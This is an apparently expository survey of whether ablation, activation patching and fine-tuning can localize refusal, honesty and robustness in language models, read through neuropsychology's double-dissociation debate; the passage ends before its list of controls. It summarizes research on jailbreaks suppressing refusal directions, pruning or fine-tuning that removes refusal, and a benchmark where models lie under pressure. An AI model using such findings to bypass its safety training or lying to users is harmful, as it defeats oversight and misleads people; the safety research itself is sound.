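# Can Selective Fine-Tuning and Ablation Localize Safety Behaviors in Neural Networks?

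## What it means to locate a safety behavior in a network

Localization is the claim that a behavior depends on an identifiable part of a neural network and not on the rest. Researchers have made many such claims about the safety behaviors of large language models, for instance that refusing harmful requests depends on a few middle layers or on a tiny fraction of the weights. They gather evidence by deleting some weights, overwriting some internal values, or retraining one part of the network while holding the others fixed, and then checking which behaviors changed.

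Doctors used similar reasoning earlier, when they inferred the function of a brain region from what patients could no longer do after an injury to it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets small groups of weights to zero and compares the procedure to lesion studies. The conclusions that such an experiment supports depend on details that are easy to leave unstated, starting with what counts as a part of the network.

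### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current large language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a final matrix converts them into a score for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers in a way that suits questions about location. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block contains several heads, which run independently and in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block works on each position separately. Each block multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix to extract its input, does its computation, and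 adds the output back to the vector. The running total, made up of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added, is called the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, but the layers pass information to one another only through it.

An experimenter can claim to have located a safety behavior at any scale of the network. The smallest scale is a single weight, which is one number in a matrix. A neuron is a row or column of such a matrix. The larger scales are attention heads, MLP blocks, and whole layers or runs of neighboring layers.

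A direction in the residual stream is a different kind of candidate. Any vector with as many entries as the stream defines a direction, and a dot product measures how far the stream points that way at a given point. Researchers look for directions because the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating all the matrices that interact with the stream would leave the model's behavior unchanged. But a direction isn't tied to one place in the network. Several layers can add to it and any later layer can read it, so finding a direction that controls refusal does not identify the layers that compute refusal.

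Nobody has settled which scale is right. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for finding a model's "safety region", the part said to carry its safety behavior. Depending on the method, the region is a set of weights, a set of neurons, several consecutive middle layers, or a set of weights inside a LoRA adapter, an add-on explained below.

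### Ablation, patching and fine-tuning

Ablation removes a part's contribution and leaves the rest of the network running. Researchers ablate weights by setting them to zero, which is also called pruning. They ablate activations, the values a network computes on a particular input, by replacing them with zeros or with their average over a dataset, or by subtracting their component along one direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

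Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then repeats the Colosseum run, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Ablating that activation would have disturbed everything in it, including the language of the sentence and the fact that it concerns a place. Patching between two well-matched prompts holds those shared features constant.

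Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, by default with every weight free to change. Restricted fine-tuning frees only chosen weights. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper, freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it, so that an input x produces

h = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is very small. For GPT-3, where d is as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough. The product BA starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model, and subtracting BA afterwards recovers the original weights exactly. This is convenient for localization because an experimenter can attach the adapter to only some matrices and remove it later.

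### How researchers measure the three behaviors

Refusal means declining a harmful request. The simplest way to score it is to search replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry". Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, instead has two judge models label each reply as complied, partial, refused or clarify. A human labeled 100 replies blind and, where the judges agreed, matched them 91% of the time. Jordan separately logs exchanges blocked by the provider's own classifier. These blocks also leave the user without help, but they are not evidence about the inside of the language model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, inspect all answers by hand and count only explicit rejections that respond to the harm in the request. They report refusals of harmless prompts separately; without that number, a model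 that refused everything would appear perfectly safe.

These scores can disagree about the same intervention. Orgad and colleagues use a classifier that grades harmfulness from 0 to 1 and gives a low grade to a reply that complies but contains nothing usable. After one of their ablations, models that could no longer refuse often produced incoherent text when asked for something harmful. This is a large improvement on the harmfulness scale, but a count of refusals would not show it.

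A model is honest when it asserts what it represents as true, whether or not it is right. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty by comparing two answers. To find the model's belief B about a checkable proposition, they ask neutral questions three times, adding two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. They use a separate prompt to pressure the model to say something false, which yields a statement S. They count the model as lying if S differs from B and as inaccurate if B differs from the facts. Evasive replies do not count as lies. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). "Belief" here means a stable pattern of answers, and the benchmark does not examine the network's internals, so locating honesty requires a further argument that some internal state is the belief.

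Robustness means keeping a behavior under unusual or adversarial input. It has no output of its own to score, so researchers measure another behavior again under attack. Orgad and colleagues, for example, grade harmfulness under eight jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safety training. Locating robustness can therefore only mean locating whatever maintains that other behavior.

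### One output, several steps

To refuse a request, a network has to detect that the request is harmful, select refusal as the response, and then generate the wording.

There is decent evidence that recognizing a harmful request and deciding whether to refuse it are separate processes in a network. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, which reduces refusal when removed and induces it when added. The LessWrong post of the same name, a longer account of the work, reports that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse.

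Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". In a reply to a reader, the researchers explained that a plain "No" counts as refusal in this test, and that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by drawing out refusal words. The unchanged "No" could therefore reflect either an unchanged judgment or a push toward negative words, so it is weaker evidence than the change to "Certainly", which such a push would not explain.

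The decision to refuse also seems separable from the wording of the refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare refusals made for safety with refusals made because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The two kinds of refusal shift the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agree most, a quarter to halfway through the network. The differences between them emerge mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify" because the network commits to refusing before it determines the grounds. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the refusals used in safety training into the statement of refusal and the reasons given for it. Models trained on the reasons alone complied with only 0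 to 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test set, so models don't need the statement of refusal to avoid complying.

Honesty involves a similar sequence of steps, which are holding a belief, deciding whether to assert it, and wording the assertion. In a lie, as Ren and colleagues define it, the belief is intact and the failure comes at a later step. Robustness can fail at more than one step. According to *HARC* (2026), jailbreaks work by suppressing both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts its reply.

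Refusal can have several correct locations in one network, and which one a study reports depends partly on how it classifies the network's functions. Li and colleagues, for example, count recognizing harmful meaning as utility (ordinary competence on harmless tasks) and only the refusing itself as safety. Researchers who count recognition as part of refusal could study the same model and report a different location.

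### Necessary, sufficient, dedicated, or changed by training

Even after an experimenter has chosen a part and a step, the sentence "refusal depends on this part" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that supports one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

A part of a network may be necessary for a safety behavior, meaning that the behavior fails without it. Ablation tests this, as does patching activations from a run that lacks the behavior into a run that has it. The part may also be sufficient, meaning that restoring it brings the behavior back, which is tested by patching in the opposite direction. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that neither property implies the other. If component C switches on only when A and B are both on, breaking A turns C off, but restoring A alone does nothing while B is still off. If C switches on when either A or B is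 on, restoring A is enough to turn C on, but breaking A has no effect while B is still on.

Sufficiency also has a stricter sense, in which the part would produce the behavior by itself. Almost no part of a language model meets this standard. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting roughly 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduced its harmful answers under jailbreaks, which they call "necessity but not sufficiency". A model with only those weights would not work.

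Dedication is the further claim that the part serves this behavior and no other, a distinction that the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber urged brain researchers to make long ago. Cutting the power to a computer stops the spellchecker, but that doesn't show that the power cable is dedicated to spellchecking. Experimenters guard against this mistake by testing the model's performance on other tasks, but they can detect damage only on the tasks they test. The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned mainly affected harmful answers, but they affected other behavior too. Most benchmark scores held up after pruning, but instruction-following dropped the most, and the pruned models refused more harmless questions about personal finance.

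Finally, the part may be where training changed the model. Zong and colleagues tested this by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into a base model with the same architecture. In one pair of models, copying the MLP weights restored 19 of 30 refusals on the TwinPrompt benchmark, while copying the attention weights restored 5. This is good evidence about where safety training changed the model, but the method can only test weights that differ between the two models. If refusal also depends on abilities the base model already had, such as recognizing what is dangerous, copying weights won't reveal where those abilities are. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* describes one way this could happen. In its synthetic setting, safety training makes minimal changes to MLP weights, and these changes steer unsafe inputs into the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a matrix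 maps to zero. Such a change redirects a computation whose other parts were already in the base model.

Changing a behavior by editing a model at one location does not confirm that the behavior is located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warns that the edited location may not have been necessary for the change, or even the best place to make it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate which claims different kinds of evidence support. If activations at a layer only predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes refusal, the researcher can say that they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result is enough to claim that this is the refusal mechanism or to make predictions about new jailbreaks.

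### What depends on the answer

Companies and users routinely fine-tune models after safety training, and this can erode refusal even when the new data look harmless. If refusal depended on a known set of weights, one could try to preserve it by freezing those weights and training the rest. But even if the original model needs those weights to refuse, freezing them may not be enough, because changes to the other weights might bypass them. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing preserved safety and one in which it did not.

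Monitoring requires only a state that reliably accompanies harmful requests, whether or not that state causes the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* builds a detector from its harmfulness clusters. On one model, Qwen2, the detector correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful content. The harmfulness signal also largely survived fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful instructions.

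Locating a safety behavior can also help show how deeply safety training changes a model. If training changed only the decision to refuse, the model would keep its full ability to produce harmful material, and a jailbreak that bypassed the refusal would expose all of it. Orgad and colleagues found evidence that training changes more than that decision. The weights behind harmful answers are easier to separate from ordinary abilities in safety-trained models than in their pretrained versions, and across checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B this separation grew gradually, especially once training on human preferences began. Yet even after they deleted those weights, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that the underlying knowledge had remained in the model.

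## The double dissociation argument

Damage that removes one ability and spares another can suggest that the two depend on different parts of the system. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task I but spares task II, and another impairs task II but spares task I. Neuropsychologists have long valued this pattern as evidence for separate mechanisms, though they have disputed how much it proves for almost as long.

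### Lashley's rats and Teuber's definition

Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, compared how brain damage affected two learned habits in rats. Rats that had learned to respond to brightness lost the habit if Lashley destroyed the area striata, a visual region of the cortex, but not if he damaged other parts of the cortex. Rats that had learned a maze lost that habit if he destroyed the area striata or any other area of equal size. Loss of sight does not explain the maze result, because blinding trained rats left the habit intact, and destroying the area striata abolished it even in rats that had been blind while they learned.

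An experimenter who damaged only the area striata would have seen both habits disappear and might have concluded that both were located there. Lesions elsewhere were needed to show that the maze habit depended on how much cortex was left, not on which part.

Lashley also found that habits differ in how much damage they can withstand. Losing more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, while a simpler one survived losses of up to 50%. A rat missing a third of its cortex would therefore run the simple maze and fail the complex one, even if both habits depended on the same tissue.

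In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber used Lashley's findings to explain why a single dissociation is weak evidence, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs his reasoning. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Suppose it spares the ability to do so by touch. The temporal lobes might serve sight and not touch, but they might also serve both, with touch surviving because it is less vulnerable. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives an everyday example: many people can walk but not run, because running demands more of the same body, while presumably nobody can run but not walk.

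Teuber therefore asked for another patient, with damage somewhere else, who could discriminate by sight but not by touch. Failure at touch would be evidence that touch is not just less easily damaged than sight. If the patient could still discriminate by sight, that would suggest that the region serving sight does not extend to the new lesion, since damage there would also impair an ability spread over the whole cortex, like the rats' maze habit. Even with both patients, Teuber could not conclude that the temporal lobes serve only sight, because he had no evidence on whether they also serve the discrimination of sounds.

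### HM and KF

In the 1960s the dominant model of memory was a hierarchy, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The case of a patient known as HM fitted this model well. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but could still repeat six digits forward and five backward. On the hierarchical model, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more, so HM had lost only the extra part.

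A patient known as KF, whose left parietal lobe was damaged in a severe head injury, had the opposite problem. Given two digits, KF could recall only the first, and did badly with letters and words too. Yet KF scored normally on a test of learning new pairs of items. If short-term memory were the only way into long-term memory, damage to it should have blocked this learning. Tim Shallice, who studied KF with Elizabeth Warrington, recalled telling her when she first described the case that it was "theoretically impossible". The finding favored a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

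KF's result was the main evidence against the hierarchy because it was a dissociation in the direction that the hierarchy ruled out. HM's result was compatible with both models. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, is skeptical of the general argument but accepts that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it.

The cases of HM and KF do not show that the two kinds of memory are completely separate. Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, makes the same point about patients who can recognize objects but not faces, or faces but not objects. These cases suggest that each system has at least one part that the other lacks, but both systems evidently share the early stages of vision.

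By this time researchers had also dropped Teuber's requirement that the two lesions be in different places, because they wanted to identify the components of the mind, wherever these were in the brain. The requirement still matters for a claim about localization.

### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if injury can damage the components separately. Two components could have different functions and still be intermingled in the same tissue. Max Coltheart, a leading defender of the method, conceded that if the brain were like this, almost any injury would affect very many components and the method "would get nowhere".

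The argument also assumes subtractivity, which means that damage can remove or impair components but cannot add new ones. Without this assumption, a patient's behavior might reflect a system that did not exist before the injury. Patients who work around a loss using intact components do not violate the assumption, though their test scores may not show the loss. Lashley thought the nervous system went further and reorganized itself. For example, people who go blind in half of the visual field may stop fixating with the normal center of the retina and use a point off to one side, where their vision then becomes sharper than at the center.

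Finally, HM and KF were different people, so combining their results requires universality, the assumption that all normal subjects share one architecture. Under this assumption, people may differ in how efficiently a component works, but not in whether they have it. The assumption applies only to people before injury. Alfonso Caramazza warned against averaging brain-damaged patients' scores because nobody can assume that two injuries had the same effect, which is why the field relies so heavily on single cases.

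### Can a double dissociation prove anything?

Teuber said that "conclusive proof" requires double dissociation. Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote of its "logical insufficiency" as early as 1968, and many more counterexamples have appeared since.

Chater and Ganis tried the inference on a system whose structure they knew, a small circuit of logic gates of the kind that stores one bit in a computer's memory. The circuit can repeat a stream of inputs as they arrive, or hold one input and ignore whatever follows. Half of the circuit lets the input through or blocks it, the other half stores and outputs a value, and both tasks use both halves. Chater and Ganis simulated 30 lesions by cutting wires and breaking gates. Five lesions abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both. These results would naturally lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that the circuit has one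 module for each task, perhaps with a switch that selects between them. The inference fails partly because a gate can break in several ways. Its output may stick at 0, stick at 1, or copy one of the inputs, and equally severe faults can have very different effects on the two tasks.

Chater's later paper describes simpler ways to misread a double dissociation. Two tasks might share a whole system except for one tiny component each. Some people cannot eat prawns and others cannot eat peanuts, but nobody concludes that humans digest the two foods with separate systems. A double dissociation can even arise when neither task has a component of its own. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot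 reach the fruit. The tasks dissociate only because each allows a substitute for a different damaged part.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, which requires performance on two tasks to rise together between one pair of conditions and move in opposite directions between another pair. A single process cannot produce this pattern if, for each task, strengthening the process always improves or always worsens performance.

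In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) agreed that a reversed association then rules out a single process, but showed that the two processes behind it need not be independent. Suppose two processes are related by p₂ = −p₁². Performance on task I depends on p₁ + p₂, which equals p₁ − p₁², and performance on task II depends on p₂ alone. As p₁ rises from zero, performance on task II steadily falls, while performance on task I rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls too. This is a reversed association, even though p₁ determines performance on both tasks.

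Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected in 2001 to the practice of selecting "pure" cases as evidence, meaning patients with one deficit and no others that would complicate the interpretation. What counts as pure depends on a theory of what the modules are, so researchers with rival theories disagree about which patients qualify. Researchers can always respond to a messy case by looking for a purer one or proposing another module, so the search never converges.

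Davies accepts that double dissociation does not logically imply separate modules, but replies that serious practitioners never relied on that implication. Empirical evidence does not entail the theory that explains it. Researchers infer separate components because these explain the pattern better than the alternatives, and a better explanation can overturn the inference. Weiskrantz took much the same view, calling it "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

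On this account, the skeptics' examples add competing explanations. When researchers worked with hand-drawn diagrams of boxes and arrows, separate modules were often the only serious explanation for a double dissociation, but simulated networks provided others. One network that David Plaut used to model reading relied on the same two sets of connections for both abstract and concrete words. Removing 20% of the connections that carried information forward severely impaired its reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections that refined the result impaired concrete words more.

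### How far the evidence shifts the odds

If several explanations are possible, what matters is how probable the double dissociation (DD) is under each. Let T₁ be the theory that one route performs both tasks, and T₂ the theory that each task has its own. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr(T₂|DD) / Pr(T₁|DD) = [Pr(DD|T₂) / Pr(DD|T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)].

The first ratio on the right measures how much the evidence changes the odds, and the second is the odds before the evidence. A double dissociation can therefore raise the odds of two routes while a single route remains more probable.

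Davies estimates Pr(DD|T₁) using data from Kim Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained a single-route network to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 copies, regular verbs stayed at 95% or more of their original accuracy while irregular verbs fell to 50% or less. One copy showed the reverse. A single-route network can therefore produce a double dissociation, but the estimated probability is only about 1.3 in a million. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such apparent dissociations as the tails of a bell curve of network performance. To complete the comparison, Davies suggests damaging a two-route network in the same random way.

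Despite the low figure, a researcher who damages thousands of copies and then picks out the most striking pair has a good chance of finding a double dissociation whichever theory is true.

Davies also uses the formula to show why Teuber was right to care about location. The example is a brain with only two locations, where a single route spread over both gives a double dissociation with probability 0.001. If there are two routes, they might also both be spread over the two locations, and the probability is again 0.001. If each route instead has its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the two patients have lesions in different places and zero when the lesions are in the same place. If the two arrangements of routes are equally likely, and the lesions are equally likely to be in the same place or different places, the probability under T₂ is 0.0255, so the double dissociation favors two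 routes by a factor of 25.5. Learning that the lesions were in different places raises the factor to 50.5.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the extra support depends on an unstated assumption that the same component is in the same place in different brains. If the routes were as likely as not to have swapped places between the two patients, knowing where the lesions were would add nothing, and the factor would stay at 25.5.

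### From patients to damaged copies of a model

Neural network researchers study damaged copies of one model instead of patients, which solves some of the problems that troubled neuropsychologists. The researchers know exactly which weights a lesion removed and can repeat it at will. They can remove 1%, 5% and then 20% of a set of weights to see how performance on each task declines. They can also compare each damaged copy with the original model, whereas there may be no independent evidence of how a patient's abilities were organized before an injury. Because the copies start with the same architecture and weights, a component cannot be in different places in different copies. Universality becomes doubtful only when researchers extend the finding to another model, which may have learned to produce the same behavior in a different place.

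The assumption that experimenters can damage components separately is harder to justify. A transformer's design does not assign weights to particular behaviors, so experimenters must decide which weights count as a component, and the same weights may contribute to many behaviors.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that misleading dissociations are easy to produce in small networks. One of their networks had 16 hidden units and learned to copy its input, except in 32 of 256 cases, where it had to flip the last three digits. Deleting one connection caused errors on half of the exceptions and only 0.4% of the regular cases. Deleting another connection caused errors on 41.5% of the regular cases and none of the exceptions. They concluded that a few units or connections can have a large influence on the output without performing any identifiable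 function on their own.

Their networks were tiny, and in a later commentary, *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization*, they argue that double dissociations in distributed networks typically do not scale up. This supports the inference for large language models but does not settle it, because the tiny set of weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned shows that small groups of weights can have outsized influence in these models too.

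The subtractivity assumption is also in doubt. When Bullinaria and Chater let their damaged networks relearn, the dissociations could appear, vanish or reverse, and relearning erased them completely in networks with spare capacity. When an experimenter removes a component from a language model, other layers can change their contribution immediately, without further training. Restricted fine-tuning does not fit the assumption, since it changes weights instead of removing them and can give a model new ways of producing a behavior.

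Experimenters working on networks also tend to search for selective lesions, while neuropsychologists mostly had to study the injuries they found. A search over millions of weights will find some that affect one test more than another, for much the same reason that Plunkett and Bandelow found their rare copy. A fair control would be to run the same search on two behaviors that nobody thinks are separate and see how clean a dissociation it finds. The experimenter should then confirm the chosen lesions on prompts not used in the search.

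For refusal, a double dissociation would need one lesion that impairs refusal but spares ordinary competence, and another that impairs competence but spares refusal. After the second lesion, incoherent replies or blanket refusals can be mistaken for intact refusal, so the model would have to keep explicitly rejecting harmful requests while still attempting harmless ones, however poorly.

Two functions may have separate mechanisms even if no double dissociation is found. Bergeron points out that distinct components can depend on one another for input. Broca's area, for example, helps produce speech by ordering speech sounds, but another region supplies the sounds, so damage to that region also disrupts Broca's area's contribution. Similarly, if a model's decision to refuse relies on a signal that the request is harmful, any lesion that destroys the signal will also impair refusal, even if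 recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are separate computations.

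## How one shared resource can imitate two separate mechanisms

Teuber wanted evidence from a second lesion because a single dissociation may show only that one task is harder than the other. But a second lesion does not always solve this problem, because two lesions that damage one system by different amounts can each leave it better at a different task. Shallice calls a dissociation a resource artifact if it arises from damage to a single system on which the two tasks depend differently.

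### Two amounts of damage to one system

Suppose a system depends on some resource, and let r be the amount it has, with r = 1 when the system is intact. In a neural network, for example, r could be the share of connections that still work. Davies assumes that damage reduces r and that performance on a task never improves as r shrinks. Performance plotted against r can still be flat in places, and the shape of the curve can differ between tasks.

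Let the score on Task II be 100r. Task I holds up better at first. Its score stays at 100 until r drops to 0.5, then falls steeply to 10 at r = 0.3. An experimenter damages one copy of the system moderately and another severely.

| | Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Copy A | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| Copy B | 0.3 | 10 | 30 |

Copy A does better on Task I than on Task II, and copy B does better on Task II than on Task I. Both tasks depend on a single mechanism, and copy B has less of it left. A clue is that B does worse than A on both tasks. The pattern could be mistaken for damage to two separate mechanisms, with the first lesion hitting the one for Task II and the second hitting the one for Task I.

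Curves like the one for Task I are realistic. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) note in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* that neuropsychologists often assume a straight line, though these are fairly rare in research on attention and performance. On well-practiced tasks, people commonly stay near a perfect score until they have lost a lot of capacity, then decline sharply. Other tasks follow an S-shaped curve, where losing up to 30% of capacity makes almost no difference to performance.

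Refusal could plausibly have a curve like Task I's. A model either refuses a request or doesn't, so an internal signal could weaken considerably before the number of refusals changed. Scores on a benchmark with questions of varied difficulty would probably decline more gradually.

### Comparing tasks and comparing copies

Davies distinguishes two patterns that people call double dissociation:

- **DD1:** patient A performs Task I significantly better than Task II, and patient B performs Task II significantly better than Task I.
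- **DD2:** patient A performs Task I significantly better than patient B does, and patient B performs Task II significantly better than patient A does.

DD1 compares the two tasks within each patient, while DD2 compares the two patients on each task. The copies in the table show DD1 but not DD2.

Only DD2, the crossover in which each copy beats the other on one task, rules out a single shared resource. Neither curve falls as r rises, so a copy with at least as much of the resource as the other must score at least as well on both tasks. The curves can otherwise have any shape.

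DD2 also avoids comparing scores on different scales, because it compares two models on the same measure, such as refusal rate. A refusal rate of 60% and a benchmark accuracy of 50% are not on the same scale, so saying that a model is "better" at refusing than at answering questions means little.

Many neuropsychologists instead required each patient's better score to be in the normal range and the other score to be below it. Davies points out that this does not guarantee a crossover. Suppose the normal range starts at 90, patient A scores 100 on Task I and 89 on Task II, and patient B scores 40 and 91. Each patient has one normal and one impaired score, but the two-point difference between the patients on Task II could easily be noise. A single resource would explain the results if the curve for Task II levels off around 90.

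Even DD2 rules out a shared resource only if that resource meets Davies's conditions, and real networks can fail to meet them. Juola and Plunkett made 1,065 damaged copies of one network that inflected English nouns and verbs, each with a random 3% of the connections removed. Occasionally a damaged copy did better on a category of words than the intact network.

### Why a crossover does not prove dedicated parts

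A crossover suggests that the two lesions differ in more than severity. It does not show that either lesion hit a part dedicated to one task. Suppose two modules both serve both tasks, and d₁ and d₂ are the damage to each, from 0 to 1:

Task I = 100(1 − 0.9d₁ − 0.1d₂)

Task II = 100(1 − 0.1d₁ − 0.9d₂)

Damage of 0.8 to the first module gives scores of 28 on Task I and 92 on Task II. The same damage to the second module reverses these scores. This is a large crossover, yet each task needs both modules for a perfect score. The only sign that the tasks share modules is the eight-point loss on the less affected task, which an experimenter could easily dismiss as noise or report as preserved utility.

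Chater gives the example of two athletes, one with blisters from too much javelin practice and the other with blisters from too much shot put practice. Each can still do the other's event, because the two events press on different parts of the hand. But both events use the whole hand, and practically the whole motor system.

There may be no separate modules at all. Shallice describes two people with blind patches in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9° from the center of gaze but not at 15°, and the other has the opposite problem. The cells that analyze the two positions do the same job at different points on a continuous map, so it makes little sense to assign them to separate subsystems. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, adds that if the brain arranges meanings in a similar way, local damage could impair one category of words even if no module handles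 that category. The same explanation could apply if a lesion stopped a language model from refusing requests about one subject but not another.

### What lesions did in small networks

Researchers have looked for dissociations in small damaged neural networks since at least 1978. David Plaut's reading network, described earlier, is close to the two-module example. Damaging one set of connections mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damaging another mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, though the network used both sets to read both kinds of word. Two patients had shown a similar crossover. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

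The network represented abstract words with fewer features of meaning. These words therefore depended less on the "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on the right meaning, and more on the direct connections. Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result and disputes only whether the two places Plaut damaged should be called "modules".

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, silenced one hidden unit at a time and then examined what each unit had learned. They first trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, on Bullinaria and Chater's task of copying an input with some exceptions. On average, silencing hurt the exceptions more for 4.75 units per network and the regular items more for 3.9, so double dissociations were easy to find.

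Their second task was to classify logical arguments. In one network, silencing hidden unit 5 caused 192 errors, all on "if … then" problems. Silencing unit 6 also caused 192 errors, all on "not both … and" problems. This clean double dissociation suggests that each unit was dedicated to one type of problem, but when Medler and colleagues examined the units' activations, they found that unit 5 was tuned to both types. The pattern of errors was therefore an incomplete guide to what unit 5 represented. The network may still not have used unit 5 for both types, since a unit can carry information that doesn't affect the network's output.

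Bullinaria and Chater thought such results were mostly a product of small networks. They had found a crossover by cutting single connections, but when they scaled down all the weights, their network made errors on 96.9% of the exceptions and none of the regular items. They found no evidence that this kind of global damage could produce a double dissociation. In larger networks, they no longer found cases where damage affected regular items more than exceptions.

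Bullinaria later investigated why size matters by comparing each connection's contribution to an output with the sum of all contributions. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the sum, which is possible because positive and negative contributions cancel, so removing one could change the answer. With 100 hidden units, very few contributions were that large. Bullinaria concluded that avoiding such effects may take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed to learn the task.

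Virginia Marchman's 1993 network, which learned English past tenses with 45 hidden units, lost regular verbs more readily than irregular ones after damage. This single dissociation seemed to contradict the finding that regular items survive damage better. Bullinaria traced it to the training data, in which irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Networks learn regular items quickly because those items change the weights in the same direction, and they learn frequent items quickly because those items change the weights more often. The items a network learns first usually end up furthest from the threshold at which its answer would change, so they survive the most damage.

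To test this explanation, Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items, showing some items of each type 20 times as often as the rest. Under moderate damage, the frequent irregular items did better than the rare regular ones, as in Marchman's network, but under severe damage the rare regular items did better. Comparing a moderately damaged copy with a severely damaged one would therefore give DD1, as in the first worked example.

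Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen, in *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*, objected that Bullinaria and Chater's training data left out word frequency. They repeated the simulations with frequencies from the English past tense. Even networks with 600 hidden units then produced double dissociations, though rarely.

Bullinaria also obtained a full crossover in a distributed network, but only by presenting irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones and comparing copies that had lost hidden units with copies that had lost connections. This is consistent with the proof that a single resource can't produce DD2, because the two kinds of damage affected the items at different rates, so no single number r described both. The same problem could arise in a language model study that pruned weights for one lesion and removed a direction from the activations for the other.

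The kind of damage can matter even for a single dissociation. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, rebuilt a published model of how people name objects. In one replication, adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than artifacts, while cutting connections impaired naming generally. With a training set from earlier work on the same model, cutting connections impaired the naming of artifacts more than animals. The pattern of impairment therefore depended on the statistics of the training items as well as the type of damage.

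### Controls for a language model study

These results suggest several controls for anyone who claims to have separated refusal from another behavior by damaging a language model.

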